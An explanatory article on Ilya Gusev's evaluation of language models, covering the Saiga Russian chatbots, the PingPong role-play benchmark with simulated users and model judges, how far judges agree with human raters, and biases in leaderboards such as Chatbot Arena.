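# Ilya Gusev on evaluating language models: human comparisons, model judges and benchmarks that change

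## Ilya Gusev, the Saiga models and how he first tested them

Ilya Gusev develops language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He made Saiga, a family of chat models for Russian, and keeps its code in a public repository called rulm. *Saiga*, his catalogue on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists twelve models. The oldest is a version of Meta's LLaMA from 2023, and the newest is a version of Google's Gemma 3. Gusev is also the sole author of PingPong, a role-play benchmark, and in 2026 he wrote a benchmark for search engines with two colleagues at Keenable.

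A developer who has trained a new model needs to know whether it is better than the previous version or a competitor's model. The answer often depends on how the developer compares them. Gusev encountered this problem before he had trained any Saiga model.

### Ways to compare two models

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that people use to compare models or systems. The simplest kind works like a school exam. Every model gets the same questions, each question has a right answer, and a program counts the correct ones. Anyone can repeat the count with little effort. However, the result is informative only if the questions are new to the model. They may not be, because developers train language models on text gathered in bulk, often from the internet, where benchmark questions also circulate.

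*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without raising its ability, and it can happen by accident. The developers of Vikhr Nemo, another Russian chat model, disclosed that 180 samples from their own 500-question benchmark had leaked into the training set. The disclosure appears in the model description available as FriendliAI's *Vikhr Nemo 12B Instruct R 21 09 24*.

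Many chatbot tasks, such as writing a letter or story or giving advice, have no single right answer. For these, testers can use a *side-by-side comparison*, in which a rater sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or calls a draw. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a large public version of this method. Visitors to its website chat with two anonymous models at once and vote for the one they prefer.

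In *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), LMSYS described human preference as the gold standard but slow and expensive to collect, so it used GPT-4 as a *judge model*, a language model that scores another system's output in place of a human rater. LMSYS warned that judge models may favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. Human raters can also favour longer answers, a tendency known as length bias.

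### Two charts and one decision

Gusev described the origins of Saiga in a 2023 article for Habr, a Russian site for programmers. prog.world has an English machine translation, *How to (Quickly) Make a Russian Local ChatGPT*. In early March of that year, an acquaintance, Sasha Kukushkin, asked whether Gusev and his colleague Sasha Nikolic were working on Russian language models and offered to help. Gusev was collecting text to train a base model, which learns only to continue a text, and Nikolic was experimenting with existing Russian base models.

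They didn't have the resources to train a new base model, so they settled on instruction training, which means taking a finished base model and training it further on examples of requests with good responses. They were about to convert their data into the format of Flan, a Google project that had done this for English, when Gusev reread the Flan paper. He took one of its charts to show that instruction training helped small models little or not at all. By his account, the largest Russian model at the time was rugpt3large, with 760 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). That put it at the very start of the chart's curve, where instruction training brought no improvement.

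A second chart, from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, contradicted the first. This chart had prompted the group's interest in instruction training. It showed that the extra training helped at every size, although the smallest model in it had more than 760 million parameters. Gusev attributed the disagreement to the data and the metric. The Flan team had automatically converted existing language-processing datasets into instructions and measured performance on standard tasks with standard scores. OpenAI had paid people to write examples and measured which answers users preferred.

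The metric alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose someone asks a small base model for a polite letter to a landlord. The model has learned to continue text, so it may well reply with several more requests for letters. After instruction training it writes a letter, and nearly every user will prefer that, even if the letter is dull. But if a standard task asks the same model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the score may hardly move, because success depends largely on what the model learned in its original training. Both measurements would be correct, but a team would invest in a bigger base model if it trusted the standard tasks and in writing instructions if it trusted user preference.

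Gusev's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the metric and how much from the data, because the two projects differed in both. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on each kind of data and scoring both versions with each metric. For Gusev's purposes, this mattered less than the practical problem that InstructGPT's method required a large set of human-written examples in Russian, which the group did not have.

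The group got around this problem by following Alpaca, a chat model that Stanford researchers had released four days earlier. Alpaca's training examples came from GPT-3 instead of from people. The group used the same method in Russian with the cheaper gpt-3.5-turbo, gathered the first data in four days and later extended the set to 30,000 examples. They trained several existing base models on it, and Gusev found the results acceptable but nothing special. He already had contamination in mind at this stage. When he published a sample of one model's answers, he included a question that ChatGPT would have refused. ChatGPT had written the training examples, so they could not have contained such a question.

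The real improvement came from LLaMA, which Gusev had doubted could handle Russian. He had read that its makers filtered out almost everything except English text and Wikipedia in twenty languages. Users asked for it anyway, and it beat every Russian base model of the time. Saiga grew out of that result. The puzzle of the two charts remains, however, because the LLaMA models had 7 billion parameters or more, and the smaller Russian models stayed mediocre after the same treatment, roughly as he would have expected from the Flan chart.

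### The Saiga test: 176 tasks against GPT-3.5

Saiga was a low-budget project. Gusev used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. He also stored the original model at reduced precision. Together, these techniques let him train a 13-billion-parameter model on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. He paid for the public demonstrations himself.

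For the main test, he collected answers to 176 tasks from a Saiga model and from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Five paid raters on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, compared each pair of answers. He reported the wins, draws and losses below. The last column is calculated from them, counting a draw as half a win, so 50% would mean the two models were equal.

| Model | Wins | Draws | Losses | Share of points |
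|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saiga 7B (first LLaMA) | 58 | 6 | 112 | 34.7% |
| Saiga 13B (first LLaMA) | 63 | 10 | 103 | 38.6% |
| Saiga 30B (first LLaMA) | 67 | 6 | 103 | 39.8% |
| Saiga 2 7B (LLaMA 2) | 53 | 7 | 116 | 32.1% |
| Saiga 2 13B (LLaMA 2) | 70 | 11 | 95 | 42.9% |
| Saiga 2 70B (LLaMA 2) | 91 | 10 | 75 | 54.5% |

Gusev gives the same 91-10-75 result in *Saiga2 70B, Russian LLaMA2-based chatbot*, the description he published with the largest model. It looks like a win for Saiga, but whether it is one depends on how much luck was involved in the selection of the 176 tasks.

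Counting each win as 1, each draw as 0.5 and each loss as 0 gives an average of (91 + 5) / 176, or 54.5%. The individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.48, which divided by the square root of 176 gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 7 points, so the plausible range is roughly 47% to 62%. Since this includes 50%, the test does not show which model is better. Leaving out the draws, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 91 to 75 about one time in four. At the same proportions, Gusev would have needed about 435 tasks for the whole range to be above 50%.

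Other differences in the table are large enough to trust. The first 13-billion model, with 63-10-103, was clearly weaker than GPT-3.5, and the 16-point gap between its score and the 70-billion model's is more than chance would readily explain. The second 13-billion model is borderline, because the top of its range is almost exactly 50%. The test is of little use for judging small differences, such as the newer 7-billion model scoring slightly below the older one, or the gain of about one point from 13 to 30 billion parameters.

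Using five raters per pair somewhat reduces the effect of one person's unusual taste, but it does not add tasks. Each row sums to 176, so the five votes on each pair must have been combined into a single verdict. A narrow majority may therefore count as much as a unanimous vote, and Gusev did not report in the article how often the five raters agreed.

The choice of opponent also complicates the comparison. Gusev named five training datasets for the 70-billion-parameter model, and four of them, judging by their titles, contain text from OpenAI's models, so the raters were comparing GPT-3.5 with a model that had learned partly from it. Gusev remarked that Alpaca's makers had in effect extracted GPT-3's answering style and transferred it to an open model. If raters respond strongly to style, a good imitation could come close to 50% even where its facts or reasoning are worse.

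His second test was less open to that effect. It used *RussianSuperGLUE*, a set of nine tasks that Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues published in 2020, modelled on the English benchmark SuperGLUE. (The name appears as "EnglishSuperGLUE" in the machine translation of Gusev's article.) The tasks cover skills such as common-sense reasoning, simple logic and judging whether one statement follows from another. In zero-shot mode, where the model sees no solved examples, ChatGPT scored 68.2% and the 70-billion-parameter Saiga 64.3%.

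The two tests ranked the models in opposite order, with Saiga slightly ahead on preference and slightly behind on right answers. Gusev concluded that the largest Saiga was on the level of ChatGPT-3.5, though inconvenient to run. That is fair if it means his tests found no clear difference, but they don't establish that the models were equal, because a range from 47% to 62% is consistent with either a substantial lead or a small deficit for Saiga.

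He also observed that, after further training, the plain LLaMA models did no better or worse than Saiga on RussianSuperGLUE. LLaMA 2 13B ranked fourth on the leaderboard, behind human test-takers, a combination of several models and a Russian model called Fred. Under those conditions, the benchmark did not measure what Saiga's instruction training had added, so a developer with no other test might have concluded that the training was wasted.

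### Refusals, and the move to other judges

Gusev was more doubtful about a comparison of two commercial Russian systems, GigaChat from the bank Sber and YandexGPT from the search company Yandex. His team's measurements put GigaChat ahead of YandexGPT and level with ChatGPT, but he warned that perhaps they should not be trusted at all. Caution made sense because Yandex released the second version of its model on the day he was writing.

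Gusev complained that YandexGPT declined to answer a considerable share of requests, which he thought partly explained GigaChat's lead. A refusal will usually lose to any reasonable answer in a side-by-side comparison, so the result reflects a company's policy on sensitive topics as well as its model's ability. That may be the right thing to measure for someone choosing a chatbot, but it distorts the comparison for someone who wants to know which company has the stronger model. Counting refusals separately would show how large the distortion is, which a total of wins and losses does not.

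Human comparison was also laborious, since each new Saiga model required 880 judgments, five for each of 176 pairs. For three successive later versions, Featherless' *saiga_nemo_12b* (2024), a hosting company's summary of a model from October 2024, lists scores on PingPong, where judge models do the scoring, and on a benchmark called RuArenaHard. RuArenaHard is probably another name for the Vikhr team's Ru Arena General, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5, Saiga's opponent from 2023. The leaderboard in Vikhrmodels' *Ru Arena General* has a second score column, "lc_score", which appears to correct for answer length. If the two names refer to the same benchmark, Gusev had largely replaced paid raters with judge models in reporting on Saiga by late 2024.

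## PingPong: a benchmark in which one model plays the user

In the Saiga comparisons, each model gave one answer to each task. A chatbot that plays a character has to stay in character throughout a conversation, even when the user argues with it, changes the subject or tries to catch it out. PingPong tests how well models do this in English and Russian.

Gusev (2024), in *PingPong*, argued that the best way to assess how well a model converses is to talk to it. But people don't have time to do that with every new model, and most popular benchmarks test only one message and one reply. Public test sets also leak into training data, even when no developer intends to cheat.

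Gusev considered several remedies for the leaks. An organiser can keep the test secret, but then outsiders cannot check the questions and have to trust the organiser. An organiser can also replace the questions regularly, as NEEDLE later did. Gusev chose a third option, in which a model writes the questions during the test, so there is nothing to leak beforehand. This suits role-play, where the user's next message should depend on what the character has just said.

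In PingPong, each model writes its own side of the conversation from the start. A simpler design would give every model the same prewritten dialogue and score how it continues, but that dialogue can help one model more than another. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real role-play conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot unchanged, and rewrote the character's earlier lines in a better and a worse style. Four models then continued both versions, averaging 4.64 on a five-point scale after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones. The gap was 0.57 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 0.10 for GPT-5.1. PingPong avoids this problem but gives up some control, since no two models face exactly the same user messages.

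### One conversation, step by step

PingPong uses three kinds of model. The *player* is the model under test. It receives a character card, which describes the character it must play, and an instruction that includes the words "Never refuse to answer". It gets no information about what the user will try.

The *interrogator* plays the user. It receives a situation, which sets out what the user wants from the conversation. It does not see the full character card, but the prompt in the paper's appendix gives it a short summary of the character, which is about as much as a real user would usually know.

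In one of the paper's examples, the player is Kurisu, a young scientist from the visual novel *Steins;Gate*, and the user tries to convince her that she is a bot. The interrogator, which plays the user, makes its case and then responds to each of Kurisu's replies. This is hard for the player because the user is right, and a model that has learned to be honest about being an AI may agree and drop the role. Simply repeating a denial may keep the player in character but make it dull.

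Judge models then read the conversation and score each of the player's turns on three criteria. Character consistency is how well the reply fits the card, entertainment is how enjoyable it is to read, and fluency is the quality of the language. The judges must explain each score before giving it. A language model produces text in order, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first.

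### Why Gusev separated the user from the judge

In version 1 of the benchmark, a single model scored the player's last reply and wrote the user's next message in the same step. This was efficient because the model had to read the conversation only once, but it made the simulated user less realistic. The model needed the whole character card to judge whether a reply fit, so when it wrote as the user, it could ask about things that real users don't know.

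Playing a user and judging also call for different models and settings. Playing a user is easier, so a cheaper model can do it. That model should also choose its words more randomly, so that the users vary, while a judge should give the same reply the same score each time. Version 2 therefore uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the interrogator and two stronger models as judges.

### Scale and cost

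PingPong pairs each of its 8 characters with each of its 8 situations, which gives 64 conversations per model. These conversations contain 288 scored turns, an average of 4.5 each. A full run costs less than $3 per model, or about one cent per scored turn.

Conversations with human users cost far more. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected conversations between people and models, and the maths tutoring sessions cost an average of $5.33 each. At that price, 64 conversations would cost about $340 per model. The tutoring sessions were longer than PingPong's conversations, but this explains only a small part of the difference in cost.

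The low price makes it practical to test a model after every round of training, which was impractical with the 880 paid judgments used for each Saiga model. Keeping the price low also limits how much the benchmark can show. The 288 turns are not independent, because a player that misunderstands a character early on will probably lose points in every later turn of the same conversation. Gusev concedes that the sample is small and that the criteria simplify what makes role-play good.

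### The length penalty and the English leaderboard

Length bias is a particular risk in role-play. A long reply has room for more gestures, jokes and references to the character's past, and a judge model may reward these even when a real user would skip them. To counter this, PingPong instructs its judges not to favour length, and its final ranking lowers the scores of models that write long replies.

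The length penalty lowers the English score of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, from 4.71 to 4.56 out of 5. That drop matters at the top of the table, where the leading models have similar scores. The penalty applies to long replies whether they are padded or deserve their score, so the order of the leading models depends partly on how strongly Gusev chose to penalise length.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another Anthropic model and one of the two judges, came first in English. The ranges of plausible values around the leading scores overlap, so the table is more useful for telling strong players from weak ones than for identifying the best. Because all models are tested on the same 64 combinations of character and situation, comparing two models on each combination could reveal a difference even where their ranges overlap.

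The winner also had a refusal rate of 28%, although the material was meant for general audiences and the player's instructions forbade refusals. PingPong reports refusals separately from the scores, which Gusev's earlier comparison of GigaChat and YandexGPT did not do. This is useful to a developer who wants to build a game, because a model that often refuses to play may be a poor choice even if its other replies are excellent.

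These results are now dated. Gusev first posted *PingPong* (2024) on 10 September 2024 and last revised it on 9 April 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two judges, went out of service in October 2025, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues mention in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). Adding a new model to the leaderboard now requires a replacement judge, and scores from a different pair of judges would not be directly comparable with the old ones. Zhu and colleagues compared 16 models in 2026, including neither of the two Claude models named above, and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall scores.

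### What generated questions leave fixed

The interrogator writes new messages in every run, so a model cannot memorise the right replies. However, the characters and situations are fixed and public. A developer could generate thousands of practice conversations with the same eight characters and eight situations, then train on the best ones. This could raise the model's score without improving how it plays other characters, even though the training data would contain no test questions. PingPong therefore makes accidental contamination less likely, but developers can still prepare for it deliberately. Using new characters would partly solve this, and they would be easy to write.

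PingPong's eight situations also leave out much of what people do with role-play models. Gusev compared them with the topics in a set of real role-play chats and found that they covered about 30% of the topics. Their share of real use may be higher or lower, since some topics are much more common than others. A model could do well in all eight situations and still be poor at something that many users want.

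### Whether a simulated user can replace a real one

The player responds only to the card and to what GPT-4o mini writes. If GPT-4o mini behaves differently from a human user, PingPong may reward the wrong skills, however good its judges are. Asking people to rate the finished conversations would not reveal this problem, because they would be rating replies to the same artificial user.

Dou and colleagues tested simulated users directly. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents and then rated the models. They then had GPT-4o play the user and rate the models too. They compared its ratings with the human ones by rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. In the table, the profile describes how a particular person writes and behaves. In the first row, GPT-4o rated the conversations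 held by real people.

| Who played the user | Words per message: tutoring | Words per message: documents | Rank correlation: tutoring | Rank correlation: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 15.5 | 32.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with a profile | 23.5 | 58.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o was a fairly good substitute for human raters when it rated real conversations. Agreement fell much further when it also played the user. Without a profile, it wrote messages that were too long and too polite, and in tutoring it spelled out reasoning that a real student would leave unsaid.

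Profiles recovered much of the loss, but Dou and colleagues had extracted them from the conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. A benchmark for new situations has no earlier conversations from which to extract profiles. PingPong's interrogator works from a situation and a short summary, which is closer to the second row of the table than to the third. Dou and colleagues' tasks also differ from role-play, and *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, describes them as narrow.

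More direct evidence about GPT-4o mini comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, slightly above the larger GPT-4o at 71.2, and the best simulator scored only 76.0. By this measure at least, Gusev's cheap interrogator was not an obviously bad choice, and a more expensive one might have brought little improvement.

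The simulators' faults mostly made the task easier. They volunteered information early and rarely complained, whereas people were sometimes angry and wrote more short messages (about 29% of theirs, against 1% of GPT-4o's). The customer-service model under test succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. In PingPong, a simulated user might similarly give up too soon when Kurisu insists that she is human, but this is a guess, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation.

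An easy user would do little harm to a ranking if it helped every player equally, but the choice of simulator can change results in ways that are hard to predict. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer and kept the same customer-service model, the success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. In a separate comparison with people in the United States, the simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderately difficult ones look easier. PingPong has one interrogator, so its results do not show whether the ranking would change with a different user.

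One possible solution is to train models specifically to act as users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that better assistants make worse simulated users, because they have been trained to be helpful and articulate. When a purpose-built user model took over the user's role in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's performance as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They attribute this drop to the user being more realistic. But when Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a model from the same project, it scored 62.0 on their index, ten points below GPT-4o mini. It sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent. A lower success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an assistant failed because its user was realistically vague or because its user was confused.

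Zhu and colleagues, whose work is closest to PingPong's subject, note that PingPong's interrogator follows a scenario and has not learned from any real person's role-play chats. For their benchmark, they collected about 1,000 messages from each of five people and trained a separate simulator on most of each person's messages. A judge model then saw a real message next to a simulated one and had to pick the human's. A model that was only instructed to act as the user fooled the judge 18% of the time, while the trained simulators did so 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The instructed model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was doing the same kind of job as GPT-4o mini, but the 18% does not measure GPT-4o mini's performance.

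The five people also seem to want different things. Zhu and colleagues used each person's past ratings to estimate how much that person would enjoy each of the 16 models. Qwen3-Max came first for one person and thirteenth for another. PingPong's entertainment score can't reflect this difference because it is the same for every user. Five people are too few to show how common these disagreements are, and they did not rate all 16 models themselves.

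Gusev believes the future of benchmarks lies in interaction with other models. Later studies support his move away from fixed dialogues, but they also suggest that the simulated user needs as much checking as the judge. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing models broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller selection of tasks. PingPong could do this with modest effort by having people take the interrogator's place in eight of the 64 conversations, one for each situation, with a few models from different parts of the leaderboard, to see whether their order stays the same.

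## How well model judges agree with people, in English and in Russian

PingPong's judge models, like its interrogator, stand in for people, and Gusev tested how well they do so. Five native Russian speakers rated 250 English and 265 Russian role-play samples, and he compared their average ratings with the judge models' scores for the same samples.

He measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

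ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of samples and d is the difference between a sample's places in the two orders. Suppose people rank four replies A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them B, A, C, D. A and B are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A judge that gives every reply one point too many loses nothing, because the order stays the same.

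The average of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.604 in English and 0.612 in Russian. The pair did better than any single judge on the final score, which combines the three criteria, but not on fluency.

### What 0.6 means when people disagree

Gusev calls these correlations strong, but the five raters agreed poorly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 in Russian and 0.25 in English, meaning that the raters in English disagreed only a quarter less than they would have by scoring at random. No two raters' scores had a correlation above 0.56.

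The judges matched the raters better than the raters matched each other because the judges' scores were compared with an average. One person's rating mixes the group's shared opinion with personal taste and lapses of attention, and averaging five people's ratings cancels much of the effect of taste and inattention.

Treating alpha as the reliability of one rater gives a rough estimate of the highest correlation a judge could reach. The average of five raters then has a reliability of 5α / (1 + 4α), which is 0.63 in English and 0.72 in Russian. A judge that captured the group's shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation equal to the square root of that reliability, about 0.79 in English and 0.85 in Russian. PingPong's pair reached roughly three quarters of that in both languages. On the same assumptions, a sixth human rater would reach only about 0.40 in English and 0.49 in Russian.

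By this estimate, the two judges predict the group's average better than one more person would. That is a good reason to use them instead of a single paid rater. The result is weaker evidence of what role-play users in general enjoy, because the group had only five members. The English raters were also probably reading in a second language, which matters most for fluency.

### Judges that score themselves

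Random scoring errors largely cancel out over PingPong's 288 turns, but a consistent preference for one player, such as a judge model's preference for its own output, does not. This self-preference is part of Gusev's case for using several judges. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own replies by 0.2 points and GPT-4o scored them fairly, the average of the two judges' scores would be only 0.1 points too high.

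In one of his experiments, six models each ranked the same eight players, including themselves. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put itself third, while the other judges put it seventh or eighth. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not favour itself in this way. In the paper's table, five of the six judges ranked themselves at least as high as any other judge ranked them. That count includes ties, which weakens the evidence, but it suggests that judges commonly favour themselves and that Haiku was an extreme case.

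Both of PingPong's regular judges also compete on its leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first in English, supplied half of its own score, so it could have benefited in a way that models that weren't judges could not. A third judge would solve this, because every model could then get scores from two judges other than itself.

Human ratings from another project suggest that Claude's first place was not due only to self-preference. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLLUX, a Russian benchmark for which experts scored the answers of seven models. Two of its 35 task types ask the model to play a character. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.40 in formal settings and 1.45 in informal ones, the highest of the seven models on both. Human writers scored higher, at 1.58 and 1.63.

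### Whether the judge or the user matters more

Gusev also compared the effect of changing the judge with the effect of changing the interrogator. He used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is based on the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order. A tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0.14 means they agree on only 57%.

The paper's text mislabels the interrogator figures, so the table below follows the paper's data tables. The last column is recalculated without Claude 3 Haiku in either role.

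| What changed | Average tau | Lowest tau | Average tau without Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Interrogator | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With all the models included, changing the judge moved the rankings somewhat more. Without Haiku, it moved them less, so the experiment does not show which choice matters more. Both matter a good deal, since even at the best average in the table, almost a fifth of all pairs are in a different order.

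Gusev then compared PingPong's ranking with those of two other benchmarks and found correlations of 0.53 and 0.84. The higher correlation is some evidence that both benchmarks measure role-play well, but they could also agree because their judges share the same bias.

### Russian rankings and a small model near the top

Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, Llama 3.1 405B did best on PingPong in English and Qwen 2.5 72B did best in Russian. A developer who used the English ranking to choose an open model for Russian users would have got worse role-play from a model more than five times as large as Qwen.

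Two public leaderboards rank models in Russian by very different methods. MERA, which researchers from industry and universities maintain together, works like an exam with 23 tasks. Only the 15 tasks with closed answers count towards the general evaluation. The other eight, which include ethics and writing code, are diagnostic. Experts wrote several prompts for each task and spread them evenly over the questions, and developers may not change the prompts or settings. This makes the results easy to compare, but none of the tasks that determine a model's rank resembles a conversation.

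Ru Arena General instead uses a judge model's comparisons with GPT-3.5, whose score is fixed at 50. The figures below come from the leaderboard Vikhrmodels published. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, usually shorter than a word.

| Model | Score | 95% range | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.90 | 82.26 to 85.63 | 448 |
| Saiga Nemo 12B (one of several versions) | 83.85 | 82.48 to 85.06 | 553 |
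| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.26 | 82.17 to 84.71 | 538 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.39 | 71.32 to 75.35 | 435 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 50.52 | 48.09 to 53.08 | 403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.00 | fixed | 221 |

Saiga's range overlaps almost completely with that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model nearly six times its size, so the test shows no difference between them. Saiga scored 33 points above Mistral Nemo Instruct, which has the same starting point, judging by the names. Gusev's further training therefore made a large difference in this test.

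The ranges cover chance variation but not the judge's biases, so the results call for some caution. Llama 3.1 405B finished ten points below the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, which is hard to explain by ability. Its answers were about a fifth shorter, so length bias may be part of the reason. Length is unlikely to explain the tie between Saiga and Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were about equally long, but it may have helped both of them against GPT-3.5.

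The leaderboard's "lc_score" column does not seem to correct for length, despite its name. YandexGPT Pro has a main score of 45.11, and its answers average 345 tokens. A model called Zariman has nearly the same main score, 44.84, but its answers average 1,748 tokens. Their lc_scores are also nearly the same, at 49.30 and 49.26. Throughout the table, lc_score follows the main score, with no visible adjustment for length.

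The PingPong paper doesn't mention MERA or Ru Arena General. Ru Arena General's results support one of the paper's findings, since Qwen 2.5 72B scored 88.25 there, far ahead of Llama 3.1 405B.

Expert ratings put two Russian models in the opposite order from both kinds of leaderboard. Martynov and colleagues report that in May 2025 T-Pro was 14th on MERA and 13th on LLM Arena, a Russian counterpart of Chatbot Arena, while Sber's GigaChat Max was 23rd and 14th. But on the 26 kinds of task that all seven models in POLLUX attempted, experts gave GigaChat an average of 1.43 and T-Pro 1.39. The order of two good Russian models can therefore depend on who or what scores them. This does not show that the leaderboards were wrong, because the gap is small and most of the people who made POLLUX work for Sber.

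### Are judges worse in Russian?

PingPong's judges did about equally well in both languages. Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *REPA*. Three native speakers compared pairs of Russian answers to about 1,000 requests, both overall and on ten types of error, such as repetition or false facts. They could prefer either answer, call both good or call both bad. Eight judge models then made the same comparisons on small sets of cases where all three speakers had agreed.

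The researchers scored the judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a judge misses a verdict people gave or gives one they did not. The best overall score was 48.8. On fluency, no judge scored above 13.6, whereas Pugachev and colleagues cite almost perfect results from similar tests in English.

This comparison between languages also reflects differences in judges and tasks, because the English results came from another study. The judges in *REPA* were Russian models or fairly small versions of Qwen, and did not include GPT-4o or Claude. PingPong used the same judges, raters and type of task in both languages, so it is the fairer test of language alone, although it covers only role-play.

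*REPA* gives a reason to doubt that model judges can score different qualities separately. Under one common rating system, Llama 2 13B came first on three of the ten error types when people compared the models, but on nine when GigaChat Max did. The judge may have formed a general impression and repeated it for each error type. If PingPong's judges do the same, its entertainment and consistency scores are less independent than they seem.

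Explicit criteria are one possible remedy. POLLUX has 66, most with a written rule for awarding 0, 1 or 2 points, and experts scored each answer only on those that suited its task. The scoring took more than 24,000 hours and cost about $262,000. When GPT-4o used the same criteria, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.674 with the experts' scores on tasks that included playing a character.

That is higher than PingPong's 0.61, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Martynov and colleagues appear to have pooled scores across criteria, and some criteria are much easier than others. Nearly every answer gets full marks for avoiding excessive repetition, and very few get any for showing initiative. A judge could reach a fairly high correlation just by scoring easy criteria high and hard ones low. The written rules did not remove self-preference, since GPT-4o tended to give higher scores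 to itself and to o1, another OpenAI model.

PingPong's two judges do worse on a leaderboard from MTSAIR, a Russian developer of language models, which compares judges with experts in side-by-side tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth and eleventh out of twelve, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.15, against 0.64 for Claude 3 Opus. However, half of that average comes from a correlation over only four numbers, the totals for the four possible verdicts, and a correlation over so few numbers is very unstable. On the other half, which uses more of the individual verdicts, the two judges reached 0.49 and 0.43. The test also uses answers from only two models, one of which is GPT-4o itself.

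More worryingly, when MTSAIR swapped the order of the two answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same answer as the winner in only 11% of cases and GPT-4o in 33%. PingPong avoids this problem because its judges score one conversation at a time.

### Human votes can mislead too

Chatbot Arena's public votes are a common reference for human preference, and ArenaHard, a popular test scored by a model judge, takes its questions from the arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of the arena's comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

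Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would average about two standard errors above its true value.

Companies can also train on what the arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data, and the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%. The arena data contains questions very similar to the test's, so training on it is much like training a model on PingPong's public characters. This isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the model need not have seen the test questions themselves.

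Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena, and they disclose this. The organisers rejected the charge of favouritism in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. That answers the question of fairness, but choosing the best of many scores still gives a statistical advantage. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in April 2026 was to list only models generally available to the public, and the ranking code was open to inspection.

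PingPong is less exposed to these problems because Gusev compared his model judges with people who rated role-play directly, but his group of raters was much smaller.

### A role-play benchmark that found no agreement

*RP-Bench* (2026) seems to contradict PingPong. Its organisers ranked models using 2,013 votes from 338 people who compared role-play replies. The rank correlations between this ranking and several produced by judge models ranged from -0.31 to just below zero. Separately, they gave a judge 168 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and it changed its verdict on 64% of them, compared with about half expected from random choices.

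The negative correlations are weak evidence against the judges. The published tables give single-reply ratings for only 11 models, and with so few, a correlation of -0.31 could easily arise by chance. Those ratings also lie within about 60 points of each other, while each has a plausible range about 260 points wide. Because the votes barely separated the models, even an excellent judge could not have matched their order reliably.

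The 2,013 votes were on single replies. When 116 people voted on complete 12-turn conversations instead, the correlation with the judge's scores rose to 0.495, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 led that ranking, whereas smaller models such as Gemma 4 26B had done best on single replies. A lively message may win a quick vote, but voters need several turns to see whether a model keeps its character consistent. PingPong's judges read whole conversations, so 0.495 is the more relevant figure for it.

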